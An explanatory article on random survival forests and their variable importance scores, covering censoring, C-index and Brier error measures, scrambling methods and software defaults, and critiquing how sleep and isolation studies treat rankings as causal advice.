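# Variable importance in random survival forests and the clinical explanation of risk

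## What a random survival forest does, and four questions asked of it

A random survival forest is a statistical method that predicts how long it will be before an event happens to a person, such as death, a relapse or a second stroke. It averages the predictions of several hundred or several thousand decision trees, each grown on a slightly different sample of the same patients. *Random Survival Forests* (Ishwaran, Kogalur and colleagues, 2008) adapted the general random forest, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, to this kind of data. *Random forests for survival data* (2024), a simulation study of eleven designs, calls the 2008 version the most popular. Medical researchers like it partly because the software can also return a score for every predictor in the model, called variable importance. Whether a ranked table of these scores can be read as a list of what matters for survival depends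 on how the forest makes its predictions and on what the reader wants to know.

### Patients who leave before the event

Most studies of survival end before every patient has died. Otieno, Häggström and Eriksson (2026), in *A comprehensive simulation study evaluating the predictive performance*, used Swedish stroke registry records on 70,289 people who had an ischemic stroke between 2015 and 2020. By the end of 2020, 19,374 of them had died. For each of the other 72%, the researchers knew only that the patient was still alive on the last day of follow-up. Statisticians call such survival times censored.

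*Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) lists three ways censoring arises: the study closes while the patient is still well, the study loses contact with the patient, or a different event makes further follow-up impossible. Dropping these patients would remove many of the longest survivors, and counting them as dead on the day of last contact would make survival look shorter than it was. Survival methods avoid both errors by including each patient for exactly as long as they were followed.

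This works only if patients who drop out have the same prospects as those who stay. Clark and colleagues give the example of people who withdraw from a drug trial because their condition is getting worse; standard methods are not valid for such data, though the bias is small when few patients drop out. A study of social isolation may have a similar problem, since people with few contacts are probably harder to keep track of.

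The arithmetic below uses four invented patients. A dies one year after diagnosis, B after three years and C after five. D is alive at last contact, eight years after diagnosis.

### How the trees grow

To grow each tree, the computer first draws n names at random from a study of n patients, putting each name back after drawing it, so some patients are drawn more than once and others never. The chance that a given patient is never drawn is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 0.368 for a study of any reasonable size. Each tree therefore grows without about 37% of the patients. These are its out-of-bag patients, and they can be used to test the tree because they had no part in building it. In a forest of 1,000 trees, each patient is out-of-bag for roughly 370.

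A tree is a series of two-way splits. All the patients in the resample start in one group, or node. The computer picks a few predictors at random (commonly the square root of the total, rounded up, so 5 out of 17), tries different ways of splitting the group on each, and keeps the split that separates the survival of the two resulting groups most sharply. It then repeats the search within each new group, using a fresh random draw of predictors. The random draws make the trees less alike, so averaging them helps more.

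The log-rank statistic is the usual measure of how sharply a split separates survival, and *Random Survival Forests* (Ishwaran and Lu, 2018) gives its formula. For each time when somebody dies, the formula takes the number of deaths in the left-hand group minus the number expected there if both groups had the same risk. It then adds up these differences and divides the sum by its standard deviation.

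Suppose that A and B live alone, and that C and D do not. At year 1, two of the four patients at risk live alone, so their expected share of the one death is 0.5. At year 3, one of the three remaining patients lives alone, so the expected share is 0.33. After that, nobody who lives alone is left. Two deaths occurred among those living alone against 0.83 expected, and the statistic is 1.70. Now suppose that A and C sleep badly while B and D sleep well. The bad sleepers also had two deaths, but 1.33 were expected, so the statistic is only 0.78. If both predictors are among the candidates, the tree divides this group by living alone, which has the larger statistic. If the random draw had included sleep but not living alone, the tree would have divided the group by sleep.

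Splitting goes on until the groups are small. In the 2008 version the limit is a minimum number of distinct death times in each final group, or terminal node. Inside every terminal node the computer then estimates a cumulative hazard, a running total of risk over time, with a formula known as the Nelson–Aalen estimator:

H(t) = sum, over every death time up to t, of (deaths at that time ÷ patients still at risk)

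If A, B, C and D made up one terminal node, H would be 1/4 after the first death, 1/4 + 1/3 = 7/12 after the second, and 7/12 + 1/2 = 13/12 after the third. D, who is censored, contributes by being counted in all three denominators. Clark and colleagues suggest thinking of the cumulative hazard as the number of events to expect per person if the event could happen repeatedly, which is why it can exceed 1.

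Ishwaran and colleagues rely on a property of this estimator that they call conservation of events. The values of H at each patient's last observed time sum to the number of deaths in the node, here 3/12 + 7/12 + 13/12 + 13/12 = 3.

To make a prediction for a new patient, the computer follows her values down each tree to a terminal node, takes that node's cumulative hazard, and averages these hazards over all the trees. For a patient in the study, it can average over only the trees for which she was out-of-bag, so that her own outcome does not affect her prediction.

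The procedure has changed a little since 2008. According to the manual for version 3.5.0 of Ishwaran and Kogalur's package on CRAN, the public archive for software in the statistical language R, by default each tree now receives 63.2% of the patients, drawn without replacement. The out-of-bag share is unchanged. The default minimum size of a terminal node in a survival forest is now 15, and at each node the computer tries ten random cut points per predictor instead of every possible one. The change in cut points matters for variable importance because age can be cut at dozens of points and a yes-or-no question about living alone at only one, so an exhaustive search favors age for reasons unrelated to survival. Ishwaran and Lu report that random cut points reduce that bias.

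### One number per patient

The average cumulative hazard is a curve, but ranking patients requires a single number. Ishwaran and colleagues add up the values of a patient's curve at the observed times of everyone in the study. The sum, which they call ensemble mortality, estimates how many deaths the study would have seen if every participant had had that patient's characteristics. Ehrlinger (2026), in *Random Forest Survival Analysis with ggRandomForests*, warns that it is a score for ranking patients, not a probability.

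scikit-survival's *Using Random Survival Forests*, a worked example from a Python library, uses data on 686 women with breast cancer, three quarters of them to grow the forest and the rest to test it. Among the test patients, three women in their thirties, each with one cancerous lymph node, received scores of 76, 91 and 103. Three women between 65 and 80, with 26 to 36 cancerous nodes, received scores from 149 to 171. Converting a score of 171 into a chance of being alive in five years requires the survival curve.

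### The C-index

The usual test of such scores is the concordance index, or C-index, which Frank Harrell and colleagues proposed in 1982. It is the share of comparable pairs in which the patient who had the event first also had the higher predicted risk. A pair is comparable if the data show who had the event first. Suppose the forest gives patients A, B, C and D risk scores of 90, 60, 70 and 20.

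| Pair | Who died first | Their scores | Right order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 90, 60 | yes |
| A and C | A | 90, 70 | yes |
| A and D | A | 90, 20 | yes |
| B and C | B | 60, 70 | no |
| B and D | B | 60, 20 | yes |
| C and D | C | 70, 20 | yes |

Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the concordance index, C, is 5/6, or 0.83. The prediction error is 1 − C, here 0.17. A model that guessed at random would score about 0.5 on both. D's date of death is missing, but D was alive when each of the others died, so all three of D's pairs count. If the last contact with D had been at year 4, we wouldn't know whether patient C or D died first. That pair would not count, and the index would be 4/5, or 0.80.

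The C-index depends only on the order of the scores. Scores of 54, 52, 53 and 51 would also give 0.83, although they are nearly equal. A forest can therefore have a good C-index and still be badly wrong about patients' chances of surviving five years. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers heavily overuse the measure, often where it does not match what they set out to learn. Importance scores in survival forests usually measure changes in an error based on the C-index, so they have the same limit. On such a measure, a predictor that makes the predicted probabilities more accurate without reordering any patients would score zero.

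The name also covers several calculations. *The C-index Multiverse* (Sierra, McLean and colleagues, 2025) compared R and Python packages and found that seemingly equal implementations can return different values for the same model. One cause is how they handle ties. If the forest gave B and C the same score, a program that awards half credit for a tie, as Ishwaran and colleagues do, would report 5.5/6, or 0.92, while one that awards no credit would report 5/6, or 0.83.

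Censoring is another cause. Harrell's version tends to be too high when a large share of patients are censored. A version that Uno and colleagues published in 2011 corrects for this by giving more weight to pairs in which the first death came late, when many patients would already have left observation. If the chance of still being under observation at that time is one half, the pair counts four times. The simplest form of the correction assumes that leaving observation is unrelated to the predictors, so the earlier concern about isolated patients, who are easier to lose, applies here too.

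According to its manual, Ishwaran and Kogalur's package now applies Uno's weights by default to both the error and the importance scores. But the manual still defines the survival error elsewhere as one minus Harrell's index, so when a medical paper reports only "the C-index" from this software, readers may not know whether it is Harrell's version or the Uno-weighted one.

Ranking patients by risk with a forest also requires choosing how to reduce each predicted survival curve to one number, such as ensemble mortality. Two patients' curves can cross, with one patient at higher risk in the first year and the other at higher risk by the fifth. Sierra and colleagues point out that different summaries can then rank the same two patients differently.

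### Four questions

The Cox proportional hazards model, an older method, multiplies a baseline hazard by a fixed factor for each predictor, called the hazard ratio. Ehrlinger (2016), in *ggRandomForests*, compares a forest for patients with a chronic liver disease with a Cox model of the same patients. In the Cox model, the coefficient for edema, or swelling from fluid, is 0.785. Patients whose swelling persists despite treatment have e^0.785, or about 2.2, times the hazard of patients without swelling who have the same values for the other predictors. A forest of a thousand trees has no such coefficient, so describing a predictor's role in it requires a summary calculated afterwards, most commonly the importance score.

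Researchers accept this disadvantage when they doubt the Cox model's assumptions. In simulations by Otieno and colleagues, the Cox model performed well when its form was right or nearly right and there were few irrelevant predictors. Tree-based methods performed better when the form was wrong or there were very many irrelevant predictors.

Some researchers choose a forest because it ranks predictors. *Epigenetic age acceleration enhances prediction of overall survival*, a study of early-stage lung cancer, cites this as an advantage of forests over Cox models. Adding GrimAge2, a measure of biological age, reduced the out-of-bag error from 38.4% to 33.6%. That result concerns prediction, but the stated aim of the forest analysis was to investigate "the effects" of accelerated aging on mortality risk, and it is easy to miss that this is a different question.

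At least four questions can hide behind the phrase "important predictor". With social isolation as the predictor, they are:

1. What does the model use? If someone scrambled the answers about isolation and ran them through the same forest, would its predictions get worse?
2. What can the data predict? If the study had never asked about isolation, would a new forest, grown without it, predict worse?
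3. Why is this patient's risk high? A widow of 78 has a score of 90; how much of that comes from her living alone?
4. What would change the risk? If somebody visited her three times a week, would she live longer?

These questions can have different answers in the same study. Suppose that isolated patients mostly sleep badly. A forest grown on both predictors will split on isolation in some places and on sleep in others, as the small example above would under different random draws. Scrambling the isolation answers will therefore make its predictions worse. A new forest grown without isolation might predict just as well, because sleep carries much of the same information.

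A ranking for the whole study can also mislead about a single patient. If very few people in the study were isolated but those few died early, isolation would barely change the error across all pairs of patients and would rank low, yet it might still account for most of the widow's score.

Doctors and patients usually want to know what would change the risk, and an example in the 2008 paper shows how different this can be from what predicts it. Ishwaran and colleagues grew a forest on 15,586 patients who had coronary bypass surgery at the Cleveland Clinic. Body mass index was among the most predictive of 36 variables. Predicted five-year survival was poor for the thinnest patients, rose with body mass index up to about 25, and then declined. When the researchers separated patients by kidney function, the pattern was much flatter among those with healthy kidneys. They concluded that thin patients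 may have died early because of kidney disease, which can also cause weight loss, and not because they were thin. A forest grown on hospital records cannot show whether this explanation is right.

If they are right, low weight is a sound predictor of early death, but feeding the patient more would do little to prevent it. Illness can isolate people much as kidney disease can make them thin. If illness is why the widow is isolated, she might enjoy having a visitor without living any longer as a result.

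## How the importance score is calculated

An importance score measures how much worse a finished forest predicts when one predictor stops carrying information. The computer first measures the forest's error on out-of-bag patients. It then scrambles the predictor, sends the same patients down the same trees, and measures the error again:

importance of x = (error with x scrambled) − (error with x intact)

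Papers usually abbreviate the importance score to VIMP. In most survival software, the error is 1 − C, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the forest ranks in the wrong order. The trees and their splits stay the same between the two error measurements.

### A worked score

Patients A and B live alone, and C and D do not. With their true answers, the forest gave A, B, C and D risk scores of 90, 60, 70 and 20, which put five of the six pairs in the right order. Shuffling the answers about living alone among the patients could swap A's answer with D's. The forest would then treat A as living with others and D as living alone, so A's score might drop to 50 and D's rise to 30. B and C would keep their answers and scores.

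| Pair (first to die named first) | Scores before | Right order? | Scores after | Right order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90, 60 | yes | 50, 60 | no |
| A and C | 90, 70 | yes | 50, 70 | no |
| A and D | 90, 20 | yes | 50, 30 | yes |
| B and C | 60, 70 | no | 60, 70 | no |
| B and D | 60, 20 | yes | 60, 30 | yes |
| C and D | 70, 20 | yes | 70, 30 | yes |

C falls from 5/6 to 3/6, or 0.50. The error rises from 0.17 to 0.50, and the importance of living alone is 0.33.

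Part of that number is luck. The shuffle could have handed everybody their own answer back, and the score would then have been zero. To see the whole range we need to know what the forest would predict for each patient under either answer. Suppose it is this:

| Patient | Score if living alone | Score if not |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 25 |
| C | 80 | 70 |
| D | 30 | 20 |

Any shuffle leaves two of the four patients with the answer "alone", so there are six equally likely outcomes. C is 5/6 in two of them, 4/6 in one and 3/6 in the other three. The average importance is 7/36, or 0.19, well below the 0.33 from the single shuffle. Programs shuffle many times and average the results to reduce this error.

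### Three kinds of scrambling

The term permutation importance refers to Breiman's original method, which shuffles a predictor's values. In the 2008 paper that introduced survival forests, Ishwaran and colleagues instead sent each out-of-bag patient down the tree as usual until the patient reached a split on the predictor, then chose the left or right branch at random. A third method always sends the patient down the wrong branch at these splits. The most widely known software for these forests, Ishwaran and Kogalur's R package randomForestSRC, offers all three methods as "permute", "random" and "anti".

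In the four-patient example, "random" and "anti" give different importances for the same patients and forest. Under "random", about half the trees that split on living alone would send A one way and half the other, so A's score would average 70, midway between 90 and 50. The other patients' scores would be 42.5, 75 and 25. Four of the six pairs would be in the right order, and the importance would be 0.17. Under "anti", every patient gets the score for the wrong answer, which gives scores of 50, 25, 80 and 30. Three pairs would be in the right order, for an importance of 0.33.

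The gap between the methods depends on how common the predictor is. Suppose 10% of the people in a study live alone. After a shuffle, about 9% of the study live alone but are assigned a "no", and another 9% don't live alone but are assigned a "yes", so the answer changes for only about 18%. "Anti" changes the route of every patient who reaches a split on living alone. The two methods could therefore rank a rare predictor and a common one in opposite orders.

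When a predictor has many values, "anti" can group patients with others whose values are very different from their own. For example, a 75-year-old who reaches a split at age 70 goes to the younger side, and if the next split there is at 60, the patient goes to the under-60 side.

Ishwaran had studied random branching a year earlier, in *Variable importance in binary regression trees and forests* (2007), because shuffling is hard to analyze mathematically. He first analyzed a cruder version, which sent a patient left or right at random at the first split on the predictor and at every split after it. He then proposed randomizing only at the splits on the predictor itself, and the 2008 paper adopted this rule. Both versions help explain why researchers often find that predictors with splits near the top of the trees get the highest scores. A wrong turn at the first split sends a patient into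 the wrong half of the tree, while a wrong turn near the bottom moves the patient from one small group to a similar one. An irrelevant predictor can also land near the top of a tree when the random draw of candidates offers nothing better, but he expected such cases to average out over a whole forest.

Medical papers seldom state which method they used, and the software's default has changed. In *Fast Unified Random Forests for Survival, Regression, and Classification (RF-SRC)*, the manual for version 3.10.0, Ishwaran and Kogalur (2026) write that they changed the default from "permute" to "anti" for speed, and that "anti" may be less accurate in some settings, such as classification when one class is rare. Setting `importance = TRUE` now selects "anti". A copy of the help page for version 2.11.0, at Quantargo, lists "permute" before "anti", which suggests that the default changed after that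 version. So a recent paper that used the default did not report permutation importance, even if its methods section describes shuffling, and its scores may not be comparable with those in an older paper.

### Scrambling a predictor and leaving it out

The score estimates how many more pairs of new patients the existing forest would rank wrongly if it could not use x. Ishwaran and colleagues warn that it does not estimate the difference in prediction error between a forest grown with x and one grown without it, though they accept that the two quantities often agree in practice. Two highly correlated predictors, such as isolation and sleep, can both have large scores, even though a forest regrown without one of them would probably predict just as well. The score of the remaining predictor may then go up.

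Published work sometimes confuses shuffling a variable with removing it from the model. *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) Outperforms Quick Sepsis-Related Organ Failure (qSOFA) Score*, a comparison of bedside warning scores in an emergency department, reports importance as a fall in the AUC, the equivalent of the C-index for yes-or-no outcomes. According to its methods section, if the AUC is 0.80 and a variable's importance is 0.09, a model without that variable would have an AUC of 0.71. But 0.71 is the original model's AUC after the variable's values are shuffled. A new model built without the variable might still reach 0.80 if another predictor carried the same information. The paper used a conditional form of the score, which shuffles a predictor only among similar patients, but that form also keeps the original trees.

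*Variable selection in social-environmental data* makes a different mistake by describing VIMP as the result of permuting each variable and refitting the forest. Splits on a shuffled column would not separate people by risk, so a refitted forest would use the other predictors instead. Its performance would roughly show how well the data can predict without the variable, whereas standard importance scores measure how much one fitted forest relies on it.

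### One tree at a time, or the whole forest

There is also a choice about when to average. Breiman's manual for the original software, quoted by Ishwaran and Lu in *Tree-Based Machine Learning Methods for Prediction, Variable Selection and Causal Inference*, defines the score one tree at a time. For each tree, the computer measures the error on that tree's out-of-bag patients, shuffles the predictor among them, and measures the error again. The importance is the average of these differences over all the trees.

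The alternative is to average the trees' predictions first, then calculate the whole forest's error before and after scrambling the variable. Suppose that 300 trees out of 1,000 split on living alone. In the tree-by-tree calculation, the other 700 contribute exactly zero because they never use that variable, so the score is 0.3 times the average increase in error among the 300. In the whole-forest calculation, the 300 changed predictions are averaged with 700 unchanged ones, so each patient's risk score shifts only a little. The shift may be too small to change the order of any two patients, in which case the importance is zero even though the tree-by-tree score was positive.

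In randomForestSRC, the `block.size` setting determines how many trees are grouped together when importance is calculated. A block of 1 gives the tree-by-tree score, and a block as large as the forest gives the whole-forest score. According to the package's help page, *rfsrc*, the whole-forest version measures a variable's "overall forest effect" rather than its average effect in a tree. The default block of 10 trees is a compromise. The page adds that smaller blocks are generally more accurate but take longer. In *vimp.rfsrc*, Ishwaran and Kogalur give code that scores the same liver disease data four ways, using "anti" and "permute" with blocks of 10 and of 1. Each version takes one line of code, so a research team could easily run the same check and report whether its ranking of variables stays the same.

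scikit-survival, the Python library, has no importance score of its own. The general-purpose library it builds on, scikit-learn, scores a predictor by how much its splits reduce impurity, meaning the mixture of outcomes within a node. With censored patients there is no such measure for a node. The size of the log-rank statistic could serve instead, but scikit-learn's code does not seem to allow that. Users therefore turn to a separate scikit-learn function, which shuffles one column of the test data, runs the patients through the whole forest, and records the fall in the C-index. In the library's worked example it does this 15 times per predictor.

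The example uses the same breast cancer data as one of the experiments in the 2008 paper, so readers can compare the two sets of scores. Ishwaran and colleagues averaged their scores over 100 forests of 1,000 trees each.

| Predictor | Random branches, out-of-bag patients (2008) | Shuffling, test patients (scikit-survival) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancerous lymph nodes | 0.037 | 0.077 |
| Age | 0.021 | 0.017 |
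| Progesterone receptor | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| Hormone therapy | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Tumor grade | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Estrogen receptor | 0.003 | −0.007 |
| Tumor size | −0.002 | 0.003 |
| Menopause | −0.002 | 0.000 |

The first five predictors are in the same order in both columns, which is reassuring. But the leading score is twice as large in one column as in the other, and the bottom three predictors are in a different order. The two calculations differ in how they scramble the data, which patients they test on and how many forests they average over, so we can't tell from the table which of these accounts for the gap. The size of a score therefore means little unless the paper describes how it was calculated.

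### Units and signs

Some papers give importance as a proportion and others multiply it by 100. In *Multidimensional Sleep and Mortality in Older Adults*, Wallace, Buysse and colleagues (2019) followed 8,668 people aged 65 and over and reported an importance of 0.94 for their sleep measures, shuffled together as one group. They give the full forest's error as 27.02%, so the 0.94 must be in percentage points. Shuffling the sleep measures would therefore raise the error to about 27.96%, which is the same as lowering the C-index from 0.730 to about 0.720. The forest would put roughly one more pair in the wrong order for every hundred comparable pairs of people.

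The lymph node score of 0.037 in the 2008 paper is a proportion, equal to 3.7 percentage points. That is about four times the sleep score, although the printed number is much smaller. The extraction functions in randomForestSRC have an option that multiplies scores by 100, so even papers that used the same package can differ by that factor. When a paper doesn't state the unit, readers can usually infer it from the overall error rate. For example, if the error is 0.27, an importance of 0.94 can't be a proportion, because it would raise the error to 1.21, and the maximum is 1.

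A score below zero means that the forest ranked patients slightly better with the scrambled values than with the real ones. This happens mostly with predictors that have little or no bearing on survival. Trees sometimes split on such a predictor by chance, and scrambling it then changes some predictions at random, improving them about as often as it worsens them. Ehrlinger describes noise as more informative than the true variable in these cases, and ignores predictors with negative or near-zero scores. *Random survival forests with multivariate longitudinal endogenous covariates* (2022), which extends the method to predictors measured repeatedly over time, treats a negative score as zero.

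To test how far chance alone can push a score from zero, Ishwaran and colleagues added 10, 50 or 100 columns of random numbers to the breast cancer data. The random columns' average absolute score was about 0.001 or 0.002. With 100 columns added, on average only 0.21 of them scored above 0.002, so the researchers used 0.002 as a cutoff and concluded that menopause, tumor size and tumor grade were unlikely to be predictive. Tumor grade had scored 0.003 before they added any noise and 0.001 afterwards. Adding the 100 columns also changed the scores of real predictors. Progesterone receptor rose from 0.009 to 0.019, and hormone therapy fell from 0.005 to 0.001. The researchers describe the ranking as reasonably consistent, which is fair for the top of the list.

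The cutoff of 0.002 applies only to that data set and that way of scrambling. In the scikit-survival example, estrogen receptor scored −0.007, and the scores from its 15 shuffles had a standard deviation of 0.009. Tumor grade scored 0.005, which is closer to zero than estrogen receptor's score, so it would be hard to defend a claim that grade matters based on that result. Ishwaran and Kogalur also note that the importance calculation draws its own random numbers and can give different results from the same forest, even with the same seed.

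### What the error measure leaves out

The C-index used so far depends only on the order of the patients. The main alternative is the Brier score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities were from what happened. At a chosen time, such as four years, each patient's error is the predicted chance of being alive minus 1 if the patient was alive or 0 if not. The Brier score is the average of the squared errors, so lower is better, and predicting 50% for everybody gives 0.25. The integrated Brier score averages this over a range of times. Weights correct for patients who left observation early, much as in the Uno version of the C-index.

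At four years, A and B have died and C and D are alive. If the forest had given A, B, C and D chances of 10%, 40%, 30% and 80% of living that long, the Brier score would be (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.04)/4, or 0.175. Suppose that scrambling another predictor, perhaps kidney function, changes these predictions to 35%, 45%, 40% and 50%. The order of the patients stays the same, so the importance of kidney function on the C-index is zero. The Brier score rises to 0.234, so the importance of kidney function on that measure is 0.059. D's predicted chance of living four years has fallen from 80% to 50%, which would change what a doctor tells D.

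The C-index can also change when the Brier score barely does. If a forest's predictions for many patients are nearly equal, scrambling a weak predictor can reorder the patients while hardly changing anyone's probability. Both measures are useful, because a hospital deciding who goes first on a waiting list needs the order, and a patient deciding about surgery needs the probability.

Several recent papers have switched to the Brier score for measuring importance. *Multimodality Stacking with Blockwise missing values* (2026), on resistance to cancer immunotherapy, uses the C-index to compare how well algorithms rank risk and the integrated Brier score to compare how well they predict survival. It measures importance with the integrated Brier score, expressed as an improvement over the 0.25 of random guessing so that higher is better. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking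 competing risks survival models* (2026) does the same for patients who may die of any of several causes. It calculates a separate score for each cause, so a predictor can be important for deaths from heart disease but not for deaths from cancer.

The importance score also depends on the time range. *Random survival forests with multivariate longitudinal endogenous covariates* (2022), which deals with repeated measurements, calculates the Brier score between two chosen times. A predictor of early deaths could score high over the first year and low over ten years. *Random Jump Forests* (Bladt and Lemvig, 2026) adapts the method to patients who move between several states, such as remission, relapse and death. It offers a logarithmic error as another option, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does.

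Importance scores based on different error measures are not on the same scale. According to *Efficient Log-Rank Updates for Random Survival Forests* (2025), good survival models typically have a C-index error between 0.25 and 0.35 and an integrated Brier score between 0.1 and 0.3, so an importance of 0.01 is a different fraction of the total error under each measure. Changes to software defaults also affect the scores. According to the latest release notes on CRAN, the randomForestSRC function for yes-or-no outcomes with one rare class now uses a Brier score by default, which changes the importance scores. The switch to Uno's weights also changed the scores of survival forests.

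### No direction and no hazard ratio

The Brier version has a property that makes the score easier to interpret. Bladt and Lemvig show what the importance would be if a model's probabilities were exactly right. The error with the true values is then only the unavoidable part, since nobody can know in advance which of two similar patients will die first. Scrambling the predictor adds the squared distance between the right probability and the one the model now gives. When a patient's chance of being alive at time t is S(t), the importance is therefore

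importance of x = average of [S(t) with the patient's own x − S(t) with a random other patient's x]²

where the average runs over patients and over time. This holds as long as the scrambled combinations of values are ones that really occur.

Squaring removes the sign, so living alone would have the same score if it were associated with a longer life by the same amount, instead of a shorter one. The C-index version also ignores direction, because it counts pairs in the wrong order without regard to who moved up or down. Some predictors, such as body mass index in the bypass surgery study, have no single direction anyway.

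The formula also shows why an importance score can't be converted into a hazard ratio: the score depends on how common a predictor is as well as on the difference in survival. If a share p of patients have a yes-or-no predictor that is unrelated to the others, and their chance of surviving five years is lower by d, two patients drawn at random differ on it with probability 2p(1 − p), and its importance at five years is 2p(1 − p)d². Suppose that 2% of participants are severely isolated and half sleep badly, and that five-year survival is 30 percentage points lower for the isolated, and 10 points lower for the bad sleepers, than for otherwise similar people. Isolation scores 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.09, or about 0.0035, and bad sleep scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005. Bad sleep ranks higher, although the survival difference for isolation is three times as large.

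A hazard ratio from a Cox model compares a patient who has a condition with one who doesn't. The number of patients with the condition affects only the precision of the estimate. An importance score depends on both the size of the difference in risk and how common the condition is.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no information about the direction or magnitude of effects. Among their single sleep measures, time in bed had the highest score, 0.21 percentage points, or about two more wrongly ordered pairs in every thousand. The score would be the same whether long or short hours in bed went with earlier death. A researcher has to plot the forest's predicted survival against the predictor to find out which, as Ishwaran and colleagues did for body mass index.

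## How studies of sleep and isolation have read the scores

Papers that rank predictors of death or illness usually end with advice, but the advice often depends on something the importance scores don't measure. An importance score measures how much a forest uses a predictor. It doesn't show whether other variables could replace that predictor, why one patient's risk is high, or what would lower that risk. Studies of sleep and social isolation are especially prone to this mismatch, because both often accompany illness and seem like things a doctor or a health service could change.

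### Sleep and death in old age

Wallace and colleagues pooled three American cohorts of people aged 65 to 99, whose average age was nearly 79. During up to 15.5 years of follow-up, 3,552 of the 8,668 participants died. The researchers sorted the forest's 47 predictors into groups. The sleep group had 15 measures, including usual bedtime, hours spent napping, snoring and use of sleeping pills. The health behaviors group covered only smoking and alcohol.

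The researchers scored each group by its joint importance, shuffling all its predictors together. As a stricter check, they also regrew the forest without each group. Finally, they grew a small forest on only age and cohort and recorded how its error changed when they added one group at a time. The full forest had an error of 27.02% and the small one 32.04%. The changes below are in percentage points of error.

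| Group | Scrambled in the full forest | Left out, forest regrown | Added to age and cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociodemographic | +3.94 | +0.21 | +1.10 |
| Physical health | +3.79 | +1.20 | −2.13 |
| Medications | +1.33 | +0.44 | −0.08 |
| Sleep | +0.94 | +0.25 | −0.82 |
| Health behaviors | +0.22 | +0.14 | +0.31 |

Age counts as part of the sociodemographic group in the first column only, which explains most of that group's fall from 3.94 to 0.21.

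The first column shows what the model uses (question 1), and the second shows what the data can predict (question 2). A new forest built without the 15 sleep measures misordered only about 2.5 more pairs of people per thousand. The other predictors made up for roughly three quarters of the accuracy that the original forest lost when the sleep measures were scrambled. In the third column, where the forest had little other information, sleep improved prediction more than any group except physical health. So the sleep answers contain a fair amount of information about who will die sooner, but most of it is also in the health and medication records.

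Two groups of predictors made the small forest worse, probably because each split considers only a random handful of predictors, and when age is not among them the tree must split on something weaker. Sex was also partly redundant, since one of the three cohorts enrolled only men.

Wallace and colleagues conclude that sleep is an important predictor of mortality and deserves a place beside the predictors doctors routinely use. That conclusion belongs under question 2, and the results support a modest version of it. Wallace and colleagues later go further, pointing out that older people cannot undo a past stroke but can change their time in bed, the timing of their sleep and their naps. They conclude that sleep is "a promising and novel target" for reducing mortality risk because it is both modifiable and predictive.

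This is an answer to question 4, what would change the risk. It assumes that changing the habit would change the risk, which a forest cannot test. Someone with heart failure may spend long hours in bed, and getting up earlier would not treat the heart failure. The researchers do say that the method does not identify a pathway to death, and they ask for studies of possible mechanisms such as inflammation. They also cite earlier work suggesting that these sleep habits influence inflammation and metabolism. With those caveats, "target" is a hypothesis to test, but a reader who sees only the ranking and that sentence will probably take it as advice.

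### What the same ranking would imply about smoking

Time in bed scored 0.21, about the same as smoking and alcohol together (0.22) and slightly above a previous stroke (0.17). If the scores measured causal effects, a health service could expect about as much benefit from changing old people's hours in bed as from ending their smoking and heavy drinking.

Smoking can be very dangerous and still get a low score in this sample, because only 298 participants (3.4%) were current smokers. If two habits are linked to the same difference in survival, the Brier version of the score is about an eighth as high for a habit that 3.4% of people have as for one that half of them have. Scores based on the C-index don't follow this exact rule, but they also shrink when few people have the habit. Some of the heaviest smokers had presumably died before 65, the youngest age in the study.

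The forest's other predictors also included some of the damage from smoking. About 13% of participants had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease that smoking commonly causes, and about 13% had survived a heart attack. When a tree can split on lung disease, a question about smoking improves its predictions less, and the improvement counts toward the physical health group instead. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that groups with fewer measures may have scored lower for that reason, and health behaviors covered two topics, compared with 15 measures of sleep. When they added physical activity for the two cohorts that had recorded it, health behaviors still ranked below sleep.

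An earlier study by Wallace and colleagues, *Which Sleep Health Characteristics Predict All-Cause Mortality in Older Men?* (2018), produced a different list of sleep measures. It followed 2,887 men for up to 11 years and included data from wrist sensors that record movement. Among 43 predictors, the forest ranked the regularity of a man's daily rhythm sixth and his minutes awake during the night eighth. A Cox model of the same men reversed the order, with hazard ratios of 1.16 for more time awake at night and 1.12 for a less regular rhythm.

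The 2019 study relied on questionnaires and had neither measure. A sleep program based on the 2018 ranking would therefore target regular rhythms and unbroken nights, while one based on the 2019 ranking would target naps and time in bed. The stated purpose of the 2018 study was to find which sleep characteristics "increase mortality risk", which is question 4, but its conclusion was more careful. The researchers hoped such work would start research on causal pathways and new interventions.

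### A recommendation on hours of sleep

Patel, Mignozzi and colleagues (2025) made a firmer recommendation in a congress abstract, *A Random Forest Algorithm For Identifying Risk Factors For Multimorbidity*. From the UK Biobank, a large volunteer cohort, they selected 137,565 people who had none of the chronic conditions on an agreed list. Over five years, 4,384 of them developed at least two. The forest treated death before that point as a competing event, meaning one that prevents the outcome being studied. Smoking, waist circumference and sleep duration ranked highest in men, and alcohol, smoking and waist circumference ranked highest in women.

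The abstract gives the direction and size of predictors' effects on the predicted risk, as well as a ranking. Patel and colleagues calculated partial dependence by setting one predictor to the same value for everybody, leaving their other answers unchanged and averaging the forest's predictions. The table gives the predicted five-year risk of developing two or more conditions, and the ranks of the top three predictors.

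| Comparison | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking: none, then heavy | 3.5%, 6.3% (1st) | 2.4%, 4.0% (2nd) |
| Waist: median, then large | 3.9%, 6.1% (2nd) | 2.6%, 5.2% (3rd) |
| Alcohol: median, then heavy | 3.8%, 4.6% | 2.4%, 4.0% (1st) |
| Sleep: 7 hours, then 10 hours | 3.7%, 6.5% (3rd) | 2.5%, 4.5% |

"Heavy" and "large" here mean the 95th percentile for each sex. The risk was nearly the same for sleeping four hours as for sleeping ten, at 6.3% in men and 4.2% in women.

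The rankings do not follow the sizes of these gaps. In women, alcohol ranked first with a gap of 1.6 points, while sleep missed the top three despite a gap of 2.0 for ten hours. In men, the gap for ten hours of sleep was as large as the gap for heavy smoking. The mismatch may be partly because few people sleep four or ten hours, so shuffling sleep would give most participants a value close to their own.

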